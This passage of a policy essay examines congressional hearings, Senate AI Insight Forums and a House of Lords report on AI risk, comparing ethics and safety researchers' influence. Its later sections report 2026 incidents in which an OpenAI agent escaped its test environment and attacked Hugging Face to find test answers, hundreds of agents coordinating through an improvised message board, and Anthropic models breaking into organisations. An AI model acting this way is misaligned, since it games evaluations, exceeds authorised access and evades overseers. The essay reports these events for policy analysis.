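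Horizon provides much of what Oduro and colleagues recommend, including lessons in how government works, introductions to officials and a full-time job working alongside them. Ethics researchers had a looser network when *Politico* compared the two sides in 2023. That September, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said that the other side was far better organised. A fellow works in an office for a year and can raise the subject whenever a new bill arrives, whereas staff can forget a briefing within a week.

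Ethics funders could afford to copy Horizon. Ten fellows on its mid-level terms would cost about $1.5 million a year in pay, benefits and training allowances. That is about 1.5% of the average yearly amount that the foundations behind Humanity AI have pledged.

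## Who testifies before lawmakers and what lawmakers take from it

Unlike the fellows who advise senators in private, witnesses at hearings testify on the public record. Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Witnesses warned about extinction at some of them, and about faked election videos or newspapers going unpaid at others. The subcommittee's members stayed mostly the same, so most of the difference came from the choice of subjects and witnesses.

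### How a committee chooses its witnesses

In Congress, the majority party chairs every committee. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing, picks the subject and invites the witnesses. The minority can usually suggest a witness or two, and the rules of both chambers let it ask for a day to hear its own witnesses on a subject the majority has already taken up. But minority members can't call a hearing, compel testimony or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

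The Judiciary subcommittee was unusual because its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, planned the hearings together. At the first hearing, Blumenthal said they would invite more industry leaders, experts and academics, and that he hoped the public would take part.

Senators can ask about any subject at a hearing, but they learn little if none of the witnesses has studied it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that military uses of AI and the details of privacy law were far outside his expertise. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue the company, Altman said he didn't know enough law to answer. Two months later, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Stuart Russell how songwriters would make a living once AI could imitate them. Russell said he wasn't an expert on copyright and recommended a colleague for a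 future hearing.

People who aren't invited to testify can still submit written material for the record. The record of the first hearing lists a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. But senators can't question a document as they can a witness, and few will read a report that long.

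Committee staff tend to invite people they already know who can come at short notice, which favours companies and think tanks with offices in Washington. Donors can therefore affect who testifies by funding these think tanks, without contacting a committee. House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not grants from private foundations. A researcher whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving or the Ford Foundation can testify before a House committee without disclosing that funding.

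### Leach's study of the six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which come to 15 hours of testimony. She first listed the witnesses and the interests they represented. She then went through the testimony in passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on which beliefs about AI kept coming up. Three did:

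- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman hoped future systems would help to cure cancer. Russell, a university professor, put the value of AI that matches humans at everything at $14 quadrillion or more.
- **Nobody can stop it.** William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image.
- **America has to beat China.** The head of a company that detects fake videos warned senators not to copy China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese systems would spread the Communist Party's values.

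Leach argues that these beliefs make present harms seem worth accepting and strict regulation seem futile or un-American. Her best evidence is that lawmakers dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with cancer and climate change, but that current systems couldn't. By July, Blumenthal was listing help with both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Her count of the witnesses is less reliable. She says industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, but her own list has 21 names. She classes eight of them purely as tech industry, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as both academics and industry, and Margaret Mitchell as both an AI ethics researcher and industry. Industry's share is between 38% and 52%, depending on how one counts the last three. Adding Helen Toner and William Saunders to all three would raise it to 62%, but both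 had left OpenAI and came to criticise the company.

The witness list is better evidence of who was missing. Four witnesses spoke about journalism, three of them for publishers and broadcasters whose work AI companies had used. Nobody spoke for a trade union or for the people who label training data, and nobody came to describe being refused a job or a loan by software.

Leach shows that the three beliefs came up often, but she gives examples instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how far they outweighed the alternatives. She also set out to find ideas that suited the industry, which made her likely to find some. She overstates her case when she writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Both rejected a pause but supported licences, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence.

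Leach shares the ethics researchers' criticism of the industry. She relies heavily on Emily Bender and describes language models as machines that copy and never learn. AI's results in mathematics have made that description hard to defend, but her point about senators dropping the words "one day" doesn't depend on it.

### May 2023: a question about extinction becomes a question about jobs

The first hearing, on 16 May 2023, had three witnesses: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Marcus, a psychologist who had founded AI companies and become a prominent critic of the industry's claims. Blumenthal began by playing a speech that ChatGPT wrote and another program read in an imitation of his voice. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators then asked mostly about elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and liability for mistakes.

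Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal read him the sentence and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called job losses his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was.

Altman did not correct him. He talked about employment, said he was optimistic about the jobs of the future, and advised senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He still did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on it.

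Senator Blumenthal, who was about to propose licences for advanced AI, took the industry's best-known warning about extinction as a warning about unemployment, perhaps because he found the literal meaning too strange to believe. Altman had ample opportunity to explain the difference.

Senator John Kennedy raised human extinction more directly. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, deliberately or not, and to name the rules they would make. Their answers were quite different:

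- Altman wanted an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before any release to 100 million people, like the review of new drugs. An agency would keep watching products after release and could recall them. He also asked for money for research on making AI trustworthy.
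- Montgomery wanted Congress to define the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate those. Companies would have to assess the effects of their systems and disclose what data they trained them on.

Montgomery's proposals were the closest to what ethics researchers wanted, since she also called for bias testing and a right to reach a human. But she represented a company that sells AI to businesses, and she opposed creating a new agency. Graham asked her how such a transformative technology could need no agency of its own. Senators who might have liked her proposals had some reason to see them as a company's attempt to avoid supervision.

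Senator Mazie Hirono asked why requiring labels on fake images would take a whole licensing system. Altman, the witness who asked most strongly for licensing, agreed that it wouldn't. He said he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems that might come later, rather than for what models could do in 2023, but he had barely described the danger those systems might pose.

The witnesses covered part of the "stochastic parrot" idea, though nobody at the hearing used the phrase. Altman's written testimony, as quoted in beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I.*, described current models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work like the autocomplete on a phone. Marcus described the errors that result, such as when a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Neither argued, as the parrots paper had, that models have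 no access to meaning. Marcus expected machines with general intelligence eventually, perhaps in 50 years.

Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but asked senators to discuss more capable systems as well. Summaries of the hearing also concentrated on the present. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told its clients that members were worried about intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, had election integrity and company liability in its headline.

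The hearing seems to have earned Altman trust more than any particular rule. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job, so Kennedy asked if other people would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. Bender objected to this kind of deference in a CNN interview a few weeks later. In *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*, Thorbecke quotes her as saying that regulators would "really miss out" if they thought only the people who build and sell AI could understand it. She suspected that companies wanted regulators to think about science fiction instead of stolen data and exploited workers.

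Her criticism fits the statement Altman and the other executives signed at the end of May better than it fits this hearing, where Altman spent nearly all his time on present problems. The trouble was that a company's chief executive explained those problems too, and nobody harmed by them was there to disagree.

### July 2023: three witnesses who feared losing control

For the hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal and Hawley invited Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio, who helped to invent modern deep learning. All three took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Blumenthal, who had read their testimony, spoke of "potentially even human extinction" in his opening remarks. In May he had thought of superhuman AI as a threat to jobs, but now he imagined a system that could, on its own, create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply.

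The transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how the witnesses divided their time. Amodei's written testimony covered present risks such as bias and privacy, medium-term misuse, and the long-term danger of autonomous systems. He spent his few minutes of speaking time on the medium-term risks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei said current models could unreliably fill in some of the missing steps, and models might fill in all of them within two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of chips, require safety tests before release, and pay for research on how to test.

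Bengio asked for licences, much more research on safety, and secure laboratories in several countries to work on defences against rogue AI. He wanted several countries involved in case one of them stopped being a democracy. Russell asked for:

- a right to know whether one is talking to a machine;
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- a kill switch that operators must use if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers;
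- compulsory recalls of systems that break the rules.

Russell thought recalls would do more than government research, because investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AI start-ups and no agency could match that. A company that might have to withdraw its product would have a reason to spend some of that money on understanding it.

All three mentioned bias or discrimination, but none of their main proposals specifically addressed it. An ethics researcher on the panel could have said what a law against it should contain.

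The senators also had priorities of their own. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, and Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and what would happen to chip supplies if China invaded Taiwan. He also read out a *Wall Street Journal* report that workers in Kenya had earned less than $4 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, and called it "immoral labor exploitation".

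Timnit Gebru and other ethics researchers had made the same complaint, but here a conservative Republican used it to argue that AI companies should employ Americans. Amodei answered that Anthropic's training method needed less of this work and that most of its contractors' staff were in the United States and Canada. No ethics researcher was present, nor was anyone who could say what the workers in Kenya wanted.

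Blumenthal said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, but they had not said that. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help with biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though perhaps not much. Bengio replied that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away. Leach found senators dropping such qualifications from promises about AI, and treats this as a sign of the industry's influence. Since Blumenthal dropped them from a frightening prediction, part of the explanation may be that politicians have little use for a range of dates.

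People also took different things from the same hearing. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for safety legislation, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal began its own summary with election security. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlighted large technology companies, supply chains and jobs going abroad. Blumenthal came away worried about extinction, at least in part, but Hawley mostly found new reasons for concerns he already had. A study that looked only at the witness list would miss this difference and predict that both senators came away worried about extinction.

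### September 2024: Helen Toner and Margaret Mitchell

The sixth hearing, in September 2024, comes closest to a direct comparison of the two research communities. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, the Georgetown think tank it funded. She had also sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and lost the struggle that followed. Mitchell had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and lost her job at Google. The other two witnesses were Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

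Toner told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AI as capable as humans. She said many of the people building it thought it would be extremely disruptive at best and could lead to human extinction. Her proposals were comparatively modest. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect employees who report dangers. She also asked for research on measuring AI, more technical experts in government, and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

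Mitchell concentrated on how companies develop and test their products. She wanted them to examine their training data, study how it affects a model's output, and document publicly what each model is for and where it fails. She also wanted them to report test results separately for different groups of people, because a system with good average results can still work badly for some groups. She drew on her own experience, including with the captioning system that had described photographs of an explosion in admiring terms. Like Toner, she supported better protection for people who speak out.

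Neither Toner nor Mitchell asked for a pause. They agreed that companies knew things about their models that the public needed to know, and that employees should be able to reveal them safely. They differed over what companies should look for. Toner was more worried about dangerous abilities, and Mitchell about systems that fail some groups of people. Congress could ask for tests of both in the same bill, at little extra cost to companies that already run them.

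The two communities agreed more at this hearing than their public quarrel would suggest, probably because of the hearing's subject. Blumenthal had asked insiders what companies were hiding, and a former OpenAI director and a former Google researcher gave similar accounts. They would have had much more to argue about if he had asked whether extinction risk deserved more money than discrimination.

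### 2025: the race with China and the parents of teenagers

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, which let them choose the subjects of its hearings. In May, Ted Cruz held a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses came from companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre firm CoreWeave. Altman now said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models.

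Two years earlier he had told Hirono that licences were for the more capable systems of the future. OpenAI's models had since become much more capable, which by his own argument strengthened the case for licences. But politics had changed, and the company now had more to lose from a delay. In June 2026, according to Stanciuc, he took a similar position, asking Congress to fund testing rather than require approval of models. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called their meeting very good and productive.

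Concern about losing control of AI persisted in Congress. It came up on 25 June 2025 at "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, the military strategist Thomas Mahnken, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official whose organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies on the risks of superintelligence.

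Clark asked for stricter limits on chip sales to China and for government tests of models for national security threats. He expected extremely powerful systems as early as the end of 2026. Beall supported competing with China but also wanted the two governments to talk about superintelligence, which neither could be sure of controlling. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that no country's AI should be released until people knew it was safe. Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked whether a government, including America's, could lose control of a system that then acted independently.

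The hearing suggests that talk of a race does not always crowd out talk of danger. Leach's third belief was in the title, yet members discussed loss of control more openly than the Judiciary subcommittee had in May 2023. The subject did affect which remedies came up, since a committee about China naturally hears about chips and spies. Clark had a reason to fear Chinese developers, but his company also competes with them, which gave him a commercial interest in limiting their supply of chips.

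Hawley, by then chair of a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, held a very different hearing that September, on harm from AI chatbots. He invited three parents. Two had each lost a teenage son to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and the third had a son who was badly harmed. Marcus had mentioned a similar death in May 2023, in two sentences among many other examples. The parents could describe what the chatbots had told their children over months, and they had sued the companies. They got Congress's attention for a present harm without needing an ethics researcher or a donor. Someone whom a hiring program has ranked too low would find this much harder because they have no comparable story to tell.

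### August 2026: 23 questions to OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, and five days later OpenAI said the intruder was one of its AI agents. Instead of solving a cybersecurity test, the agent had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. In his 2023 testimony, Russell had proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers.

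MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations and experts asked Congress for hearings. The first House members to act were Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. They asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

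A week later Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Johnson for hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, along with independent experts. They cited the escapes and the millions of workers AI might replace. Democrats were in the minority, so they could only request hearings. The second letter went to Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations three times without the company noticing for months. Casar and 21 other members signed it, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

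The third, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) also published, put 23 numbered questions to OpenAI over the names of 29 members. They asked when the agent got onto the internet, who was monitoring it, and whether OpenAI could have stopped it sooner. Other questions would have been at home in a paper by a safety researcher. The members wanted to know:

- what objective the agent was pursuing, why it had acquired that objective, and how OpenAI had scored its performance;
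- whether any model had left notes to help later models escape the company's control;
- how often in the past year a model had gone beyond its authorised limits;
- whether OpenAI would go on pursuing AI that can improve itself before it had better safeguards.

None of the 23 questions concerns discrimination, copyright or the people who label data, which is reasonable in a letter about a break-in. The questions are still a large change from May 2023, when Altman could answer a question about his worst fear without saying what it was. The change came from the left wing of the Democratic Party, which has no particular connection to effective altruism. A real incident gave its members something specific to ask about, as the deaths of teenagers had done for Hawley.

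OpenAI answered on 31 August. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient, mainly because the company had not released its logs. He cited technical reports that OpenAI had pointed him to, which described a much larger incident than the company's first account had. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times.

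Some of these facts came from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. Casar therefore depended partly on researchers from the safety community, much as senators had depended on Altman to explain AI in 2023. But he objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators, supervised their access and given them only six days, and that they could not look at anything after 13 July.

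His follow-up letter lists nine groups of questions that OpenAI had still not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any law enforcement agency. He set a new deadline of 15 September. A letter from minority members has no legal force, so OpenAI could choose what to answer. At a hearing under oath, Altman would have had to answer or refuse in public, and a committee with subpoena power could have demanded the logs.

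### The House of Lords weighs the claim about extinction

Congressional hearings rarely end in a shared conclusion. Each senator can leave with a different idea of what the witnesses said, and nobody has to decide whether a warning is plausible. A British parliamentary committee normally publishes a report of findings its members have agreed on, and the government has to reply.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did this in *Large language models and generative AI*, which it published on 2 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit. It had heard 41 witnesses, almost twice as many as the six Senate hearings, and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee sorted the dangers by size and judged how soon each might arrive:

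- **Immediate risks**, such as cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and child abuse images, needed action straight away. AI made existing crimes easier and cheaper.
- **Catastrophic risks**, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, were unlikely within three years, but nobody could rule them out.
- **Existential risks** were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The committee called the concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract ministers from more urgent problems.

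The committee accepted a form of the distraction argument. It thought Rishi Sunak's government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety and should pay more attention to AI's economic opportunities, copyright and competition. It also warned that the largest companies might shape the rules for their own benefit.

Even so, the peers took safety researchers' requests seriously. They wanted compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models, since they thought it naive to rely on companies' promises. They also asked the AI Safety Institute to work out how a catastrophe could happen and what the warning signs would be, because nobody had agreed on any. Lawmakers can support both measures even if they find extinction far-fetched.

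The committee's forecasts are harder to defend than its recommendations. Nobody had a tested way to predict what AI would be able to do in ten years, and the committee did not show how it got from conflicting testimony to "highly likely". But it put its judgement in writing, with dates, so people can hold it to account, whereas Blumenthal's "couple of years" did not commit anyone on his subcommittee.

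## The Senate's closed AI forums and other private briefings

In the autumn of 2023, while committees held public hearings on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran nine meetings closed to the public, called AI Insight Forums. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". Some guests thought AI might kill everyone, some thought Congress should deal with discrimination first, and some thought the fear was hype. Sixteen of the seventeen guests published written statements, so readers can compare what the rival camps told the same senators.

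### How the forums worked

Schumer organised the forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Schumer said that hearings, which consist mostly of senators' questions, would not work for a subject this complex, according to VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer*. In the forums, guests were meant to challenge one another while the four hosts moderated. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that more than 65 senators came to the first forum, on 13 September, but could not ask questions.

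The hosts kept reporters out and published no transcript, but they did publish the guests' names, Schumer's opening and closing remarks, and written statements from most guests after the first forum. Elizabeth Warren, one of the senators who attended, called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". Young said in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* that the format would let senators explore the issues in depth.

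Most private contact with lawmakers leaves much less of a record. In the summer of 2023, the same four senators arranged three AI briefings for their colleagues, one of them classified. A year later, IBM brought up to 100 executives to Washington to discuss AI legislation with lawmakers, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Companies don't have to publish the arguments they make in these meetings.

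### Who got a seat

The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said they wanted developers and users of AI, their suppliers, academics, unions and civil rights leaders to attend. They did not explain how they chose individuals. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow, but no public document shows whether the fellows suggested guests.

There is no reliable count of guests by type for all nine forums. Miller counted the first six together and described the third in detail, and guests at the eighth can be counted from the published guest list.

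| Forum | Guests | Companies and investors | Civil society, unions and think tanks | Universities | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six together | 108 | 44 | Nearly 40 | 14 | About 10 |
| Third, on the workforce | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Eighth, on "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Companies had slightly more seats overall than any other group. They dominated the first forum, which drew by far the most senators. About 60% of its 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, came from well-known technology companies. Companies also dominated the ninth forum, on national security, where Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests. That count seems to leave out think tanks, which Miller had earlier included under civil society, so the figures can't simply be added together.

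AI ethics researchers were better represented at the forums than at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing that July, which had none. Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury attended the first forum. Margaret Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan attended the fourth, which covered hiring, lending and policing. But the fourth forum gave its 16 guests only two hours, or at most seven and a half minutes each on average. When Mitchell was asked what else she would have liked to discuss, she wrote "EVERYTHING". Several people who were there told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the time.

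### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum, on 6 December, had an hour for risks and an hour for solutions. Besides the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any of it. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked guests to avoid "clumsy" comparisons of AI with electricity or nuclear power, though several had already made both comparisons in their written statements.

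He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(hope)" and a "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) would end in disaster. The hosts never published the answers. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Miller that his own figure was in the double digits. Stuart Russell refused to give one, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He said several guests had answered zero, and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI.

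Nobody outside the room can check Russell's observation. Even if it is accurate, a financial interest doesn't always lead to an estimate of zero, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction that May. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, made the opposite accusation in writing, that non-profits invent dangers to raise money and large companies exaggerate them to get rules that keep out competitors. But guests told Miller that those present quickly rejected the theory of regulatory capture.

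The lack of a transcript matters most for the hosts' account of what the guests agreed on. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points that Schumer thought everyone could accept. One was that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, if the leading companies became more open. But *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) argues that open-source language models dramatically increase the risks, because anyone can remove their safeguards. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) warns that releasing the most capable models openly could be catastrophic. At least two guests had therefore disagreed in writing with a point that Schumer presented as common ground.

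### Haven's case for starting with present harms

*Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) asks Congress to legislate first on harms that Americans already suffer, such as racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, accepts that a doomsday scenario is possible but says nobody can prove or disprove it. Politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did to people and cities, but she sees no comparable evidence about AI.

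This describes arms control after 1945 well, but governments took nuclear weapons seriously before they had that evidence. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, almost six years before anyone tested one. Haven could reply that physicists had already split the uranium atom and could calculate what might follow, whereas AI researchers have no such theory. Bengio partly concedes this, writing that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory.

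Haven's complaint that the threat cannot be disproved applies most strongly to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Bourgon argues that AI will soon surpass people at most mental tasks, that nobody understands how such systems work inside, and that people will therefore lose control of them. He thinks the most likely result is human extinction. No experiment could refute that prediction until someone had built such a system. Bengio says only that catastrophe is a distinct possibility, and many parts of his argument can be tested, such as whether a system will deceive people or copy itself. Haven herself gives an example of this kind of evidence, in which researchers tested whether AI could help people design new poisons and learned more about the danger.

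In 2023 she could fairly describe a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as a thought experiment. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so part of that scenario is now real, though people could still stop them.

Haven also argues that laws against present harms would prepare the government for new ones. This is partly convincing, because an agency that could make a hospital stop using biased software would have inspectors, legal powers and experience it could also use against a dangerous model. But many of the laws she wants would apply only once someone was using a system, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Russell's proposal to require proof of safety before release would not have applied yet either. Bengio wants proof before a developer finishes training, which would at least have come earlier.

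### Omaar's particle collider and Ng's estimate

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objected to the language of "God-like AI". Omaar (2023) compares it to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did neither, and she thinks halting the research would have been a mistake.

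But physicists could explain beforehand why the collider was safe. For billions of years, cosmic rays had struck the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying it. No one has a comparable argument that AI systems more capable than people would be safe. Russell wants developers to supply one, so the history of the collider supports his position at least as well as hers.

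Omaar does not dismiss the risk. She writes that experts disagree and lawmakers cannot tell which of them is right, so the first task is to find out which dangers are plausible. She proposes an institute modelled on SETI, the search for intelligent life beyond Earth. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to tell if someone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. Clear tests would help everyone in this dispute, but if Bourgon is right, an announcement that AGI had arrived would come too late to be much use.

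Ng tried to calculate the danger. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, breaks one route to extinction over the next 100 years into three steps:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng puts this below 0.1%.
- Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: below 1%.
- It gains the means to kill everyone: below 1%.

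Multiplying these gives at most one in 10 million. The longtermist calculation for AI safety grants used a chance of one in 1,000 this century. If Ng's figure covered the whole risk, the benefit of a £10,000 donation would fall from 10,000 lives to one, and anti-malaria bednets would be a better use of the money.

Ng calls the calculation an illustration, and its weak point is the multiplication. Each figure has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A system that wanted to wipe out humanity would have good reason to hide it, so other systems might easily miss it. If the second step had a 20% chance and the third 10%, the total would be one in 50,000, 200 times Ng's figure. Ng also considers only one route, while Bengio describes others, including a gradual loss of control as organisations hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors.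 Still, Ng's method is more useful than a thirty-second p(doom), because a critic can say which step is wrong.

Ng and Haven both used the distraction argument but wanted different things from Congress. Haven wanted enforceable rights for people affected by AI systems. Ng supported rules for particular uses, such as lending and medical devices, but opposed rules for AI models themselves, which he compared to electric motors. A motor can drive a blender or a weapon, so governments regulate those products, not the motor. The comparison works as long as people decide what the technology is for, but Bengio fears a system that pursues a goal of its own.

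### Who has to prove that AI is safe

Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that potentially dangerous models are safe, as drug companies have to do for new medicines. Bengio also wanted a regulator to have an off-switch. Russell proposed that developers should at least have to prove that their systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people, and that the government should remove any system that does.

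Strictly applied, the rule against defamation would have taken ChatGPT off the market, because chatbots in 2023 often invented facts about real people and no developer could prove that its model would never do so. The rule would also have protected people from a present harm, so a proposal from someone who fears extinction from AI could have helped them more than many civil rights bills.

Bourgon made the most ambitious proposals. He wanted licences for the most advanced AI, a registry of powerful chips, and an international coalition that would not build AI smarter than people until scientists agreed it was safe. Under his plan, governments would keep the chips for advanced AI in a few monitored data centres, with no exceptions for their armed forces. These measures would be reasonable if Bourgon's estimate is close to the truth, but extremely costly if Ng's is.

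Two of the statements also cite work by people in effective altruism's network. Bengio, a leading advocate of regulation, directs senators to testimony from RAND and a list of policy ideas from Open Philanthropy for similar regulatory proposals. Omaar, a sceptic, sorts AI's dangers into accidents, misuse and disruption of the wider world, and credits part of that scheme to a 2019 article co-written by Remco Zwetsloot, who later ran the Horizon fellowship. These citations show that the ideas were circulating among experts, but not that any senator adopted them.

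### The roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page policy roadmap. In it, the senators asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation on dozens of subjects. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development.

In the section on risk, the senators encourage companies to test their systems and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. They also ask committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. Under national security, they ask committees to define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, which is close to what Omaar proposed. They do not propose licences, an off-switch or a duty on developers to prove safety.

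The roadmap largely leaves out existential risk. Roll Call reported just one mention in the roadmap and its accompanying material, which is an undercount because the introduction also names "potential doomsday scenarios". Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, complained that the United States had done nothing to restrict work that could lead to existential or other serious harm. In April he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney doubted that the proposal would pass that year because, he said, Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

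Groups concerned with present harms were just as disappointed. The roadmap supports a federal privacy law and calls for existing civil rights law to apply to AI, but on discrimination it acknowledges only that "some have concerns" about harmful bias. Law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix (Miller and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, 2024). Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a guest at the first forum, said the senators had "missed an opportunity" (Roll Call, *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024). Schumer called the roadmap balanced, and Frazier notes that it was meant to give committees a starting point (*The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024).

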